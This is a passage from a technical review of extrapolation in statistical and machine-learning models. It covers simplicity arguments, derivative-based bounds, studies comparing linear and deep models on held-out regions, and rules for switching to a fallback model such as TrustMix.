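As for the second premise, the best-known theoretical case for simplicity comes from statistical learning theory. Sterkenburg (2023), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, reconstructs it for classifiers. The VC dimension of a class of functions is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way, so a simple, inflexible class has a low VC dimension. With $n$ training examples and VC dimension $d$, the gap between a function's error on the sample and its true error shrinks roughly like $\sqrt{d/n}$, for all functions in the class at once. A simple class therefore gives a better guarantee that the function that best fits the sample will predict nearly as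 well as any other in the class.

This guarantee is relative to the best model in the class, which may still be poor. It also assumes that new cases come from the same distribution as the training data, which is a more serious problem for a fallback because a fallback is meant for cases where that assumption fails. The line fitted to $y=x^2$ in the first section was accurate on new points from its training interval but badly wrong farther out.

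The tradeoff between bias and variance is a better defence of the second premise, since a line can predict better than even the correct curve when the data are few and noisy. But how few depends on how large the curvature is relative to the noise, so this supports using a line in problems of that kind and gives little reason to prefer simple models in general.

### Simpler in which terms?

The third premise depends on the variables, because a straight line in $\log x$ is a curve in $x$. Aguilar and colleagues use the functions $x^2$ and $4^{x-1}$, which are equal at $x=1$ and $x=2$ and never differ by more than 0.27 in between. The first is a straight line on a plot of $\log y$ against $\log x$, and the second is a straight line on a plot of $\log y$ against $x$. Linear extrapolation from nearly the same data to $x=10$ therefore gives 100 in the first pair of variables, 262,144 in the second,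 and about 27 or 28 if a line is fitted to either function in the original variables.

Sometimes theory identifies the right variables. By Kepler's third law, the logarithm of a planet's orbital period is a linear function of the logarithms of the orbit's size and the star's mass. The same paper fitted models to 1,881 planets that orbit their stars at less than half the Earth's distance from the Sun, and tested them on 481 planets farther out. Linear regression on the logarithms had an error of 3.8%, compared with 79% for a neural network on the original variables. The simple model extrapolated well, but the reason for using logarithms came from physics.

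Two more objective measures of simplicity, parameter count and VC dimension, don't settle the matter. Sterkenburg gives the standard counterexample to counting parameters, the curves $\sin\alpha x$, which have one parameter where a line has two, but infinite VC dimension. VC dimension is more robust because it doesn't depend on how the functions are written, and it ranks lines below quadratics. But it can't choose between lines in $x$ and lines in $\log x$, which have the same VC dimension because taking logarithms only relabels the inputs.

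A constant is simpler than a line on any of the usual measures, so if a lack of data is a reason to drop the curvature, it seems to be a reason to drop the slope too. Keeping the slope because the training data support it doesn't resolve this, since in many cases they also support a curvature. Occam's razor ranks the candidates by simplicity but doesn't determine how simple the fallback should be. The default fallback in TrustMix is a constant.

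Hsieh concedes that there is often no unique way to apply the principle, citing two standard criteria for choosing a model, the Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). Both reward fit and penalise parameters, but by different amounts. If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the sums of squared errors of a line and a quadratic on the training data, the AIC favours the quadratic when $n\log(R_1/R_2)$ exceeds 2, and the BIC when it exceeds $\log n$, which is 4.6 for 100 points. On 100 points from Hsieh's toy function, the AIC would choose the quadratic in about 48% of samples and the BIC in about 22%, so they would select different models roughly a quarter of the time. Both also measure fit within the range of the data, while the forecaster needs help outside it.

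Hsieh accepts that linear extrapolation is not guaranteed to beat nonlinear extrapolation on any particular dataset. The razor is best understood as a rough guide. Whether it works depends on facts about the problem, and a forecaster can do better by stating those facts as assumptions.

### What assumptions buy

Suppose the base model has learned the function exactly up to the edge of the data, $x=a$, and the task is to predict $f(a+h)$. An assumption about the unseen region limits this value to some interval. The midpoint of that interval then has the smallest worst-case error, because any other prediction is farther from one of the ends.

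First assume only that the slope beyond $a$ is never steeper than $L$, upward or downward. Over a distance $h$ the function can rise or fall by at most $Lh$, so

$$f(a)-Lh\;\le\; f(a+h)\;\le\; f(a)+Lh .$$

The midpoint is $f(a)$, the constant continuation. It doesn't depend on the slope at the edge, because this assumption allows the function to turn sharply just past $a$.

Now assume instead that the curvature never exceeds $M$ in size. The curvature bound derived earlier gives

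$$f(a)+f'(a)h-\frac{Mh^2}{2}\;\le\; f(a+h)\;\le\; f(a)+f'(a)h+\frac{Mh^2}{2},$$

and the midpoint is $f(a)+f'(a)h$, which is linear continuation. Parabolas reach both ends of this interval, so no other prediction has a smaller worst-case error. Constant and linear continuation are therefore each the best rule under a particular assumption. Neither derivation leads to the global linear fit, which needs the stronger assumption that the relation is close to linear everywhere.

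The table applies this to a function with value 9 and slope 6 at $x=3$, as $y=x^2$ has.

| Assumption beyond $x=3$ | Possible values at $x=6$ | Best prediction | Worst-case error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope between −6 and 6 | −9 to 27 | 9 (constant continuation) | 18 |
| Slope between 0 and 6 | 9 to 27 | 18 | 9 |
| Curvature between −2 and 2 | 18 to 36 | 27 (linear continuation) | 9 |
| Slope between −6 and 6, curvature between −2 and 2 | 18 to 27 | 22.5 | 4.5 |

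With both limits in force, the best prediction is the flattening curve $9+6h-h^2/2$ rather than a constant or a line. Adding assumptions narrows the interval, but it also adds ways to be wrong. If the function continues as $x^2$, its value at $x=6$ is 36, and only the interval from the curvature limit alone contains it.

### Bounds from derivatives seen in the data

Where would a modeller get $L$ or $M$? In *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference*, Pfister and Bühlmann take them from the data. They assume that some chosen derivative, in each direction, is never more extreme outside the data than it is inside. For the first derivative and one input, let $s_{\min}$ and $s_{\max}$ be the smallest and largest slopes within the data. For a new $x$ to the right of the data, the limits are

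$$\max_{x_0}\big[f(x_0)+s_{\min}(x-x_0)\big]\quad\text{and}\quad\min_{x_0}\big[f(x_0)+s_{\max}(x-x_0)\big],$$

where $x_0$ ranges over the region that the data cover. Each $x_0$ gives a valid limit, and the method keeps the tightest. Inside the data the two limits coincide with the function itself, so the method changes nothing there. Outside, Pfister and Bühlmann prove that the midpoint minimises the worst-case mean squared error, given their assumption.

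For the sine between $-\pi$ and $\pi$, the slope ranges from −1 to 1, so the limits at $2\pi$ are about −3.14 and 3.14. That interval contains the sine's value of 0 and excludes the polynomial's 11.9. If the polynomial had produced the data, the limits would be almost the same, but the true value would lie far outside them.

The choice of derivative matters as much. For $y=x^2$ observed between 0 and 3, slopes run from 0 to 6, so the method gives a range of 9 to 27 at $x=6$, which misses the true value of 36. With second derivatives, which equal 2 throughout the data, both limits are exactly 36. There are no observations beyond $x=3$ to show which derivative to use.

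Pfister and Bühlmann tested the method on two real datasets, predicting trees' dry leaf mass from crown area and abalones' age from size and weight. They sorted the trees by crown area and the abalone by shell length, cut each dataset into eight parts, and predicted each part from the other seven with intervals meant to contain 80% of outcomes. Intervals from standard forests and neural networks contained too few outcomes in some held-out parts. The intervals with extrapolation limits avoided this but were somewhat too wide.

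This is good evidence that the assumption can be reasonable in practice. But only two of the eight parts lie beyond an edge of the data. The other six lie between other parts, so most of the test concerns gaps. According to the paper, mathematical guarantees for extrapolation must rest on "uncheckable conditions".

### Other assumptions have the same price

A modeller can also assume that the function belongs to a known family, such as polynomials of a given degree. Under this assumption, if the true and fitted functions agree closely within the range of the data, the difference between them outside that range is also bounded, but the bound is very loose for polynomials of high degree, as the Chebyshev example showed. Wei and colleagues derive similar bounds for polynomial and kernel regression. They use the family of functions and the input distributions of the training data and the new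 region, but need no outcomes from the new region.

Under very strong smoothness assumptions, the error can fall exponentially as the number of samples grows, at least within a limited region. *Into the danger zone* (2026) shows that extrapolation with this rate is unstable, meaning that small errors in the data can become large errors in the prediction. If the extrapolation is stable, its error can fall only as a power of the number of samples.

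Another approach adds information about the unseen region. In *Anchor-Based Function Extrapolation with Proven Bounds and Projection Guarantees* (2026), the modeller supplies reference functions, called anchors, with a tolerance for how far the true function may be from each. If the tolerance is too small, the method can exclude the true function. Engelke and colleagues instead describe assumptions about the tails of the input and noise distributions. For one method based on such assumptions, the relative error of the predicted median stays bounded past the largest observation, but only up to a limit that depends on the sample size.

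### Real problems are not adversarial

The functions constructed above show only that extrapolation could fail. Nobody picks a river's response to snow to make forecasts fail, and such functions may be so rare in hydrology that a forecaster can ignore them. This objection is fair, and it is why a record of past performance is some evidence that a method will work.

The record has to come from outside the training region, though. Aguilar and colleagues ran 300 trials of choosing among four linear regressions for data from a sine. One regression used $\sin x$ and $\cos x$ as inputs, two used powers of $x$, and one used $x$ alone. Cross-validation within the training region selected the sine and cosine regression in 244 trials and a polynomial in the other 56. Testing the candidates on a strip just outside that region selected the sine and cosine regression in all 300.

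Such a test extends the known region, but that region still has an edge. A function can match the sine throughout the window and the strip and then diverge from it, as the second construction shows when $b$ is set to the strip's outer edge. To trust the winner farther out, the forecaster has to assume that whatever made it succeed on the strip still holds there.

The same applies to a record across many problems. Suppose a fallback beat the base model on all six independent problems drawn at random from some population. With 95% confidence, its success rate in that population is then at least $0.05^{1/6}$, or about 61%. Hsieh's six datasets justify less confidence, because they were not a random sample and the nonlinear model was competitive at Jersey. Even a perfect record would apply to a new problem only if that problem belonged to the same population, and the six datasets can't establish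 that it does.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald's answer to the general difficulty is that a modeller can state what is known about the problem at hand and justify a method relative to that, without proving that the method suits the whole world. By this standard, a fallback's success on earlier storms in Beijing is good evidence that it will work on the next storm there, but much weaker evidence that it will work for snow on the Stave River.

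## Simple against complex models on held-out regions

Hsieh's six datasets all come from environmental science, and a track record counts for more when it covers many kinds of problems. Other researchers have compared simple and complex models on materials, climate simulations, living cells and tabular data. Their results vary widely, partly because the test inputs in several of these studies were not outside the training data.

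### Nine datasets with whole clusters removed

In *Interpretable models for extrapolation in scientific machine learning*, Muckley, Saal and colleagues (2022) compared one-variable linear regressions with random forests and neural networks on nine scientific datasets of 158 to 4,175 rows. Six of the datasets concern materials, such as the strength of concrete and the melting temperature of compounds. The other three concern fish weight, airfoil noise and abalone age.

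To simulate extrapolation, the researchers divided each dataset into three to ten clusters of similar inputs and randomly assigned whole clusters to a training, validation or test set. They also split each dataset the ordinary way, row by row, and made ten splits of each kind per dataset.

The linear model's single input was an engineered feature, a new variable built from the old ones. A program raised the original variables to various powers or took their logarithms, then multiplied two to five of the results together. It repeated this 500,000 times per split and kept the product that correlated best with the outcome in the validation set. For the strength of concrete, one such product was

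$$\frac{\text{cement}^{1/2}\cdot\text{day}^{1/4}}{\text{fine aggregate}^{1/2}\cdot\text{water}^{3/2}}.$$

The random forests and neural networks used all the original variables, about 100 in the largest case. Muckley and colleagues divided each model's root-mean-square error by the standard deviation of the test outcomes, so always predicting the test average would score 1.

| Test set | Line, median error | Black-box models, median error | Comparisons the line won |
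|---|---|---|---|
| Random rows | 0.67 | 0.33 | 13% |
| Held-out clusters | 0.81 | 0.77 | about 40% |

Neither the black-box models nor the linear model predicted well outside the training clusters, where the black-box models kept only a small part of their lead. Converted to $R^2$, the black-box models' median fell from 0.89 to 0.41, and the linear model's fell from 0.55 to 0.34.

The comparison also favours the line because the search for its feature used outcomes from the validation cluster, which the black-box models never trained on. The search therefore selected a feature that had already worked in a second region. When the researchers gave the black-box models the same feature, the models' extrapolation improved or stayed the same in most cases, so some of the line's success comes from the feature. A line in that feature is a curve in the original variables, not a global linear fit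 or a linear continuation. The researchers also ran a global linear fit on the original variables, but the errors and win rates in the table are for the line in the engineered feature.

The black-box models also ran with the default settings of a standard software package. Muckley and colleagues defend this by arguing that tuning often improves interpolation but worsens extrapolation. That is a fair point about tuning on random rows, but tuning on the validation cluster might have helped the black-box models the same way it helped the line.

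It is hard to tell how far outside the training data the test inputs were. Clustering can split a continuous cloud of points into adjacent pieces, so some test points were probably close to training points, and a middle cluster can have training data on all sides. The researchers had also removed every row with a value more than three interdecile ranges from the median (the interdecile range runs from the 10th to the 90th percentile). If a dataset had a rainfall column, this rule would probably remove a storm like the one over Beijing. The study therefore tests models on moderately new regions and has little bearing on record-breaking inputs.

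For fish weight and for the heat capacity of organic molecules, the linear model almost always beat the black-box models on held-out clusters. In both datasets the engineered features typically had a squared correlation with the outcome above 0.85, which Muckley and colleagues suggest as a rough sign that a linear model will extrapolate better. This makes sense for fish, because their weight depends on their volume and a random forest can't predict a weight above the highest in its training data. But the researchers calculated these correlations on the full datasets, including the test clusters, and a forecaster wouldn't have that test data. A linear model can also be competitive when the correlation is lower. The best feature for abalones reached only 0.56, and the linear model still matched the best black-box model to within the error bars.

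### Climate emulation

Earth system models simulate the atmosphere, oceans and land together, and one emissions scenario can take weeks to run. Researchers therefore train emulators, which are fast statistical approximations of these models. *The impact of internal variability on benchmarking deep learning climate emulators* (Lütjens, Ferrari and colleagues, 2024) compares linear pattern scaling, a decades-old emulator, with deep networks on ClimateBench, a standard set of emulation tasks.

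Linear pattern scaling consists of two linear regressions. The first predicts the global temperature change $T$ from cumulative carbon dioxide emissions $x$, and the second predicts a local variable $y_{ij}$ in each grid cell from the global temperature:

$$\hat T=wx+b,\qquad \hat y_{ij}=w_{ij}\hat T+b_{ij}.$$

Linear pattern scaling has about 27,700 parameters, while ClimaX, the deep model that researchers had cited as the best on ClimateBench, has 108 million. But linear pattern scaling had the lowest error for local temperature, precipitation and extreme precipitation. It did not have the lowest error for the daily temperature range, which depends strongly on aerosols, which the emulator does not take as inputs. ClimateBench also scores global averages, and each model did better than the other on six of the twelve scores overall.

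This was not a test of extrapolation, because the test data were the years 2080 to 2100 of a medium-emissions scenario, and the training data included one scenario with lower emissions and two with higher emissions. Lütjens and colleagues recommend adding out-of-distribution scenarios to future benchmarks. They also list cases where pattern scaling is known to fail, such as overshoot scenarios, in which temperatures peak and then fall.

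The linear model did surprisingly well on precipitation, which responds nonlinearly to warming. The explanation is natural variability, the fluctuation in temperature and rainfall over years and decades that occurs even when emissions don't change. ClimateBench averages only three simulations per scenario, which leaves much of this fluctuation in the data. A flexible network can fit a wet decade in those simulations as if emissions had caused it.

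To test this, Lütjens and colleagues used a climate model with 50 simulations per scenario. They trained both emulators on averages of $n$ simulations and always scored them against the average of all 50. For precipitation, the linear emulator was better at $n=3$, the two were about equal at $n=6$, and the network was better at larger $n$. At $n=50$, the network's error was 0.0748 mm per day, about 5% lower than the linear emulator's 0.0785. For temperature, the linear emulator was better at every $n$, and at $n=50$ its error was 0.099 °C, compared with 0.135 °C for the network.

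A simulation in which the true function was known and nonlinear showed the same pattern. As $n$ grew, the linear fit's bias stayed constant while the network's variance shrank, and the network became more accurate than the line at about three simulations. The same tradeoff made a line better than a quadratic below 54 training points in the toy example, and it doesn't require extrapolation.

The researchers trained the network until its error on the test data stopped improving, which gave it a small unfair advantage. This makes the line's better result on temperature more convincing and the network's 5% lead on precipitation less convincing.

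### Predicting the effects of altering genes

Biologists can raise or lower the activity of a chosen gene in living cells and measure how thousands of other genes respond. There are far too many combinations of genes to test them all, so several groups have built deep learning models to predict the responses. Some are foundation models, which are trained on data from millions of cells and then adapted to particular tasks.

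Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested five foundation models and two other deep models. In the first task, the training data contained 100 genes activated one at a time and 62 pairs activated together, and the models had to predict the results for 62 other pairs. The simplest serious competitor adds up the two separate effects. If $\mathbf y^{A}$ and $\mathbf y^{B}$ are the measured activity levels (on a log scale) after activating each gene alone, and $\mathbf y^{0}$ the levels in untreated cells, it predicts

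$$\hat{\mathbf y}^{AB}=\mathbf y^{A}+\mathbf y^{B}-\mathbf y^{0}.$$

All seven deep models had substantially larger errors than this formula.

These test inputs lie outside the training data, at least by the hull definition. If we write each experiment as a list of zeros and ones, with one digit per gene, every experiment is a corner of a high-dimensional cube, and no corner is a weighted average of the others. The additive formula is then a linear extrapolation, and it works well because the true effects are nearly additive. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues detected a departure from additivity in 5,035 (4%) of the 124,000 combinations of a gene pair and a measured gene.

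Biologists often want to find those departures, but the additive formula can't detect them because it predicts that there are none. No deep model detected them better than a baseline that always predicts the activity levels of untreated cells.

The second task was to predict the effect of altering a gene that no training experiment had altered. A gene's name has no numerical range, so a model has to use other information to relate the new gene to familiar ones. None of the deep models consistently beat a simple linear model, or even the average response across all training experiments. The most accurate approach was a linear model that took its description of each alteration from experiments on a different type of cell. The comparison used only four datasets, all from cancer cell lines.

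### The dispute over scoring

In several replies, researchers argue that the usual scores favour simple baselines. Suppose that altering a gene shifts 20 of 1,000 measured genes by one unit each. Predicting no shift gives a total squared error of 20. A model that predicts all 20 shifts exactly but is off by 0.15 on each of the other 980 genes has a total squared error of about 22, so it scores worse, although it is far more useful to someone looking for the genes that respond.

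*Diversity by Design* (2025) reports that common scores often fail to detect models that predict the same average response for every alteration. It proposes giving more weight to the genes that respond most. In October 2025, *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics* compared 13 scores on 14 datasets. On the scores that best separated good predictions from uninformative ones, deep models beat three baselines (the average response, untreated cells and linear models) and sometimes the additive formula.

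The replies didn't settle the matter. *Systema*, a 2025 benchmark of ten datasets, found simple averages about as good as the established deep models. In April 2026, *Signal, Bounds, and Baselines* corrected the scores much as the replies had, and still found that deep models often failed to beat linear baselines by a meaningful margin on seven datasets. In *The Delta Gap* (2026), a trivial linear baseline beat every deep variant on one of the standard datasets. A 2026 review, *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, concludes that "the jury is still out" and advises choosing scores to suit the intended use.

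Results from newer models are more favourable to complexity. *In-silico biological discovery with large perturbation models* (2025) introduces a deep model that outperformed its competitors in every setting tested, but those competitors were also complex, so the result is little evidence about simple models. Cole, Huizing and colleagues (2026) provide more informative evidence in *Foundation Models Improve Perturbation Response Prediction*, where they tested over 600 models. They also saw no clear benefit from foundation models on the dataset of gene pairs that Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues had used, but on larger datasets some foundation models clearly beat simple baselines. In one cell line, the best of them closed 77% of the gap between the performance of predicting the average response and the limit imposed by experimental error.

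That winning method used a simple final prediction step, which averages the responses of the most similar genes in the training data (nearest-neighbour regression). The foundation model only supplies the measure of similarity. The best measures drew on databases of known interactions between genes and proteins. Several more elaborate predictors that started from the same descriptions did no better. Comparing "simple" with "complex" models is therefore partly misleading here, because additional knowledge about the new genes produced the improvement.

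*Where Simple Baselines Fail* (2026) comes closest to addressing when to fall back on a simpler model, because it scores each alteration separately. Across nine datasets, simple baselines nearly solved about 40% of the cases and did poorly on another 30%. Deep models did better on the difficult cases, where they identified which genes respond and in which direction, but not how strongly. The average over all cases hides this advantage because easy cases dominate most test sets.

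The difficult cases were those with responses unlike the dataset's average. This can be true even though *A low-rank decoder bottleneck bounds reliability in foundation-model perturbation prediction* (2026) found that one family of deep models is reliable only when a response is close to one from training. A response can be far from the average and still close to one training example. A baseline that predicts the average does poorly on such a response, but a model that can find the matching example will predict it well. On unusual alterations of this kind, switching from a deep model to an average would make predictions worse.

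### Where the stronger model stays stronger

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found that, across many image models, accuracy on familiar test data correlated strongly with accuracy on shifted data, such as satellite and wildlife photographs from new settings. This suggests that complex models don't generally lose their advantage on unfamiliar images. The correlation held across architectures, training-set sizes and training durations, but was weaker for some artificial image distortions and for a set of tissue images.

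*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) found a similar trend in tabular data, with a correlation of 0.81 across 15 tasks and 19 types of model. Part of that correlation may come from differences in difficulty between tasks. A task that is easy on familiar data is often easy on shifted data too, which produces a correlation even if the ranking of the models changes within each task. In the same benchmark, no model consistently beat the baseline methods.

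More recent evidence comes from pretrained tabular models such as TabPFN. These are large networks that train on huge numbers of tables, many of them artificial, and can then make predictions for a new table without further fitting. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues, 2026) tested nine of them on three TableShift datasets. In one, the models predicted voter turnout in the South from data on other US regions. In another, on lead in children's blood, the shift was between levels of household poverty. All nine models lost some accuracy under shift, but those that did better on familiar data tended to do better on shifted data as well. However, on a home-loan dataset, two versions of TabICL had the best scores under shift despite middling scores on familiar data.

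This is evidence against replacing a strong model merely because the population has changed, but much weaker evidence against replacing it when inputs leave the training range. A Southern voter can have the same age, income and education as a voter elsewhere, so the training data still support most predictions in the South. The 223 mm storm was unlike anything in its model's training data. Loza and colleagues also compared the pretrained models only with one another, so their study doesn't show how a linear model would have fared.

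### Pretrained models beyond the training range

Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TabularMath*, did include linear models. They turned 100 school arithmetic problems into short programs and ran them with different numbers to produce tables of inputs and exact answers. Each model trained on 102 rows with smaller answers and predicted the 26 rows with the largest. About 96% of these test answers were larger than any in the training data. The table gives the median $R^2$ over the 100 problems and the share of predictions that were correct after rounding. $R^2$ is negative when a model does worse than predicting the average test answer for every row.

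| Model | Median $R^2$ | Exact answers |
|---|---|---|
| Symbolic regression (searches for a formula) | 1.00 | 76.1% |
| Degree-2 polynomial | 0.94 | 38.0% |
| TabPFN v2.5 | 0.76 | 7.8% |
| Linear regression | −0.76 | 14.7% |
| Largest training answer, every time | −1.67 | 3.9% |
| Random forest | −4.30 | 0.0% |

On a typical problem, the pretrained model, TabPFN, did much better than linear regression. The data contain no noise, so linear regression's low variance gives it no advantage to offset its bias. Many of the rules multiply quantities, as in a price with a discount and a tax, $p(1-d)(1+t)$, and a linear model can't represent a product. However, linear regression got every test answer exactly right on 14 of the 100 problems, while TabPFN did so on only two. A simple model with the right form beats a flexible one that approximates it, and symbolic regression did best because it searches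 for the right form.

In 82% of the test rows, every basic quantity stayed within its training range, so the novelty lay mainly in the size of the answer and in combinations such as a high price with a high tax rate. *Do Tabular Foundation Models Know Physics?* (2026) tests inputs that are themselves outside the training range. Its example is an oscillation that gradually dies down, measured without noise for a limited time. The pretrained models' predictions follow physical laws within the sampled range, but the models don't learn enough about those laws to extrapolate beyond it.

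With measured data, linear methods look better. *Tabular foundation models for robust calibration of near-infrared chemical sensing data* (2026) compares models that predict a chemical property from the light a sample absorbs, using 54 datasets. The standard linear method in this field is partial least squares (PLS), which condenses hundreds of wavelengths into a few weighted sums and fits a linear regression to those. A tuned TabPFN was the best model overall. In the 23 datasets that contained outcomes outside the training range, every other model performed less well relative to PLS than it did overall. The tuned TabPFN and ridge regression, another linear method, stayed closest to PLS, while boosted trees and a neural network fell further behind.

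### Why these contests don't test a switch

Nearly all of these studies ask which model is better when a forecaster uses it for every test input. A fallback raises a narrower question. Let $q$ be the share of inputs that the switching rule flags as unfamiliar, and let $B$ and $S$ be the average errors of the base model and the simple model, with subscripts for familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Using the simple model everywhere changes the average error by

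$$(1-q)(S_{\text{fam}}-B_{\text{fam}})+q\,(S_{\text{unf}}-B_{\text{unf}}),$$

while switching only on unfamiliar inputs changes it by the second term alone. Since $q$ is usually small, the first term tends to decide the contest, and it has no bearing on the switch. The two can easily point in opposite directions, as in these invented cases with $q=5\%$.

| | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar inputs: base model, simple model | 10, 14 | 10, 8 |
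| Unfamiliar inputs: base model, simple model | 60, 40 | 30, 35 |
| Average error, base model everywhere | 12.5 | 11.0 |
| Average error, simple model everywhere | 15.3 | 9.35 |
| Average error with the switch | 11.5 | 11.25 |

In the first case, the simple model is a good fallback even though it is less accurate than the complex model on the held-out regions. In the second, switching to the simple model makes the predictions worse, despite its better accuracy on the held-out regions.

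The climate results, though limited, resemble the second case. Pattern scaling predicted local temperature better inside the range of the training scenarios, which supports using it for temperature throughout rather than switching to it at the edge. The gene results on average error have the same limitation, since a baseline can have a lower average error by doing well on the easy cases that make up the majority.

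Muckley and colleagues' held-out clusters are more relevant because all the test inputs come from new clusters, so the scores measure the second term directly. Always switching to the linear model there would have raised the median error from 0.77 to 0.81. The linear model had a lower error in about 40% of the comparisons, but to benefit from switching, a forecaster would have needed to know in advance which ones.

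Cheng and colleagues sorted test cases by their outcomes, but a switching rule can't flag inputs whose outcomes will be out of range, because a forecaster doesn't know the outcome when choosing a model. The same problem applies to the 23 near-infrared datasets on which PLS improved relative to other models. The near-infrared study also identified outliers from the spectra alone, which a rule could do in practice, and found some in 48 datasets. On these outliers, PLS rose slightly in the rankings and the tuned TabPFN fell, but TabPFN still led by a smaller margin. Like Hsieh's rank correlation, however, these rankings would barely change in response to the rare absurd prediction that a fallback is meant to prevent.

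## Deciding when to switch

A forecaster who wants to use a simpler model only where it helps has to decide when to distrust the base model and what to predict instead. Most switching rules start from a deviation score, which is not enough on its own to make either decision.

### What a deviation score leaves open

A model can predict well on an unusual input. A ReLU network trained on a linear relation can extrapolate it almost perfectly, and at Jersey the nonlinear model did well on mild outliers. A model can also predict badly on an input with a low unusualness score, such as an ordinary day after half of Beijing's coal plants close, or the April day between the January and July clusters. Where the outcome is mostly noise, the base model's errors are large even on familiar inputs, but no fallback would reduce them.

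The score also contains no information about the fallback. The Beijing storm is equally far from the training data whether the fallback is a line that predicts a negative concentration or a constant at the average of 96. To choose between two predictions, a forecaster has to compare their expected losses at that input, and distance is at best a rough proxy for one of those losses.

### The break-even point

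Suppose the base model has a loss of 10 on inputs where it fails and 1 on all others, while the fallback always has a loss of 3. If a share $p$ of the flagged inputs are failures, keeping the base model on them costs an average of

$$10p+(1-p)=1+9p.$$

This exceeds 3 when $p$ is greater than 2/9, or about 22%. Switching can therefore reduce the expected loss even if three quarters of the flags are false alarms, because each failure caught lowers the loss by 7 and each false alarm raises it by only 2. With a worse fallback, a larger share of the flags must be real failures. If the fallback's loss were 8 on the inputs where the base model fails, each failure caught would lower the loss by only 2, and more than half of the flagged inputs would have to be failures.

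The same detector can be useful in one application and harmful in another, depending on how common failures are. For example, a detector might flag 80% of failures and 5% of all other inputs. If 2% of inputs are failures, about 25% of the flagged inputs are failures, and switching to the simpler model on flagged inputs slightly lowers the average loss. If only 1% of inputs are failures, the share among flagged inputs drops to about 14%, and switching raises the average loss.

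A cutoff can clear the break-even point on average and still not be the best one. Suppose half of the flagged inputs are moderately far from the training data, where the learned model fails 10% of the time, and half are very far, where it fails 60% of the time. The overall failure rate is 35%, so switching on all of them gives an average loss of 3, compared with 4.15 for never switching. But switching only on the very distant half lowers the loss to 2.45. The best cutoff is the distance at which the learned model has a 2 in 9 chance of failing. Finding that distance requires outcomes from regions with little training data, which a percentile of the training distances doesn't provide.

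### Hard and gradual switches

A hard switch uses the base model $f(x)$ up to a cutoff and the fallback $s(x)$ beyond it. It is easy to explain and check, but the forecast jumps at the boundary. If the base model predicts a concentration of 60 there and the fallback 96, a tenth of a millimetre of extra rain can move the forecast by 36. A gradual switch uses a weight $w$ that falls from 1 towards 0 as the deviation score rises:

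$$\hat y(x)=w\,f(x)+(1-w)\,s(x).$$

Blending the two predictions removes the jump and can also be more accurate than using either one alone. Suppose the mean squared error is 4 for the base model and 12 for the fallback, and their errors average zero and are uncorrelated. If the base model gets a weight of $w=0.75$, the blend's mean squared error is $0.75^2\times4+0.25^2\times12=3$, so the fallback improves the forecast even though its own mean squared error is three times the base model's. The benefit shrinks or disappears if both models tend to be wrong in the same direction, which can easily happen when they are fitted to the same data.

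Gradual weighting protects less against absurd values than a hard switch, which drops the base model's prediction entirely. If the base model predicts 5,000, a remaining weight of 5% still adds 250 to the forecast.

### How TrustMix works

TrustMix, the method of Ziomek and colleagues, is a gradual switch between whole probability distributions. The base model supplies a distribution $p_f(y\mid x)$ for the outcome, the user chooses a fallback distribution $p_0(y\mid x)$, and the prediction is

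$$p(y\mid x)=T(x)\,p_f(y\mid x)+\big(1-T(x)\big)\,p_0(y\mid x).$$

The weight on the base model, called the gate, is

$$T(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{\,g(D(x))}},$$

where $D(x)$ is the deviation score and $g$ is a small neural network. All the weights in $g$ are positive and its activation functions never decrease, so a larger score can never raise the weight on the base model. As the score grows without limit, the weight tends to zero, whatever values the fitting produces.

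By default, $D$ is the squared Mahalanobis distance of the network's internal features, not of the raw inputs. The score is therefore usable for photographs, where distances between raw pixels mean little. In deeper networks, TrustMix averages the distances at several layers. However, a strange input can produce ordinary features, and the score then stays low.

For regression, the default fallback has a constant mean $\mu_0$ and variance $\sigma_0^2$, taken from the base model's predictions on the training data. If the base model predicts $f(x)$ with variance $\sigma_f^2$, the mixture has mean and variance

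$$\mu=Tf+(1-T)\mu_0,\qquad \sigma^2=T\sigma_f^2+(1-T)\sigma_0^2+T(1-T)(f-\mu_0)^2.$$

TrustMix outputs a normal distribution with this mean and variance. The last term in the variance adds uncertainty when the two predictions disagree. For example, if the base model predicts 10 with a standard deviation of 1 and the fallback predicts 4 with a standard deviation of 3, then at $T=0.5$ the combined prediction is 7 with a standard deviation of 3.7, which is larger than that of either model.

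The default variance is too small because it is based on predictions, which leave out the noise in the outcomes. If the base model explains half of the variance in normally distributed outcomes, the fallback's nominal 95% interval contains only about 83% of them, even on familiar data. Using the mean and spread of the outcomes would avoid this, and some networks drift towards those values on their own.

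The fitting uses only in-distribution validation data, which the base model did not see in training. It minimises the negative log-likelihood by adjusting the gate and a factor that rescales the base model's spread. This can work because validation inputs vary in their distance from the training data. If the base model is already worse on the more distant ones, the gate can learn this trend. Ziomek and colleagues tested this by deleting part of the validation data. Deleting the most distant points usually harmed predictions on unfamiliar data much more than deleting the same number at random.

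The gate therefore extrapolates too. Its form guarantees that the base model's weight won't rise beyond the most distant validation point, but how fast the weight should fall there has to be guessed from nearer points. If the base model does equally well at all the distances in the validation data and then fails abruptly farther out, the validation data contain no sign of that failure.

### What the TrustMix tests measured

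Negative log-likelihood scores the whole predicted distribution. For a normal prediction it is

$$\tfrac12\log(2\pi\sigma^2)+\frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

Ziomek and colleagues report their regression results as negative log-likelihood (lower is better), interval coverage and interval width, so a large improvement may mean only that the model stopped being overconfident. For example, a Gaussian forecast that misses by 4 with a stated standard deviation of 0.5 has a negative log-likelihood of 32.2. With a standard deviation of 4, the score falls to 2.8, although the point prediction is no closer. Reducing overconfidence is valuable, but Hsieh asked whether the predictions themselves came closer to the truth.

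One competing method uses the same deviation score to widen the base model's spread but has no fallback, so it never changes the point prediction. Comparing against it helps to separate the two effects. The table gives median scores on unfamiliar data, where lower is better.

| Test | Original network | Spread widened with distance | TrustMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial functions, same typical size everywhere | 18.99 | 2.18 | 1.44 |
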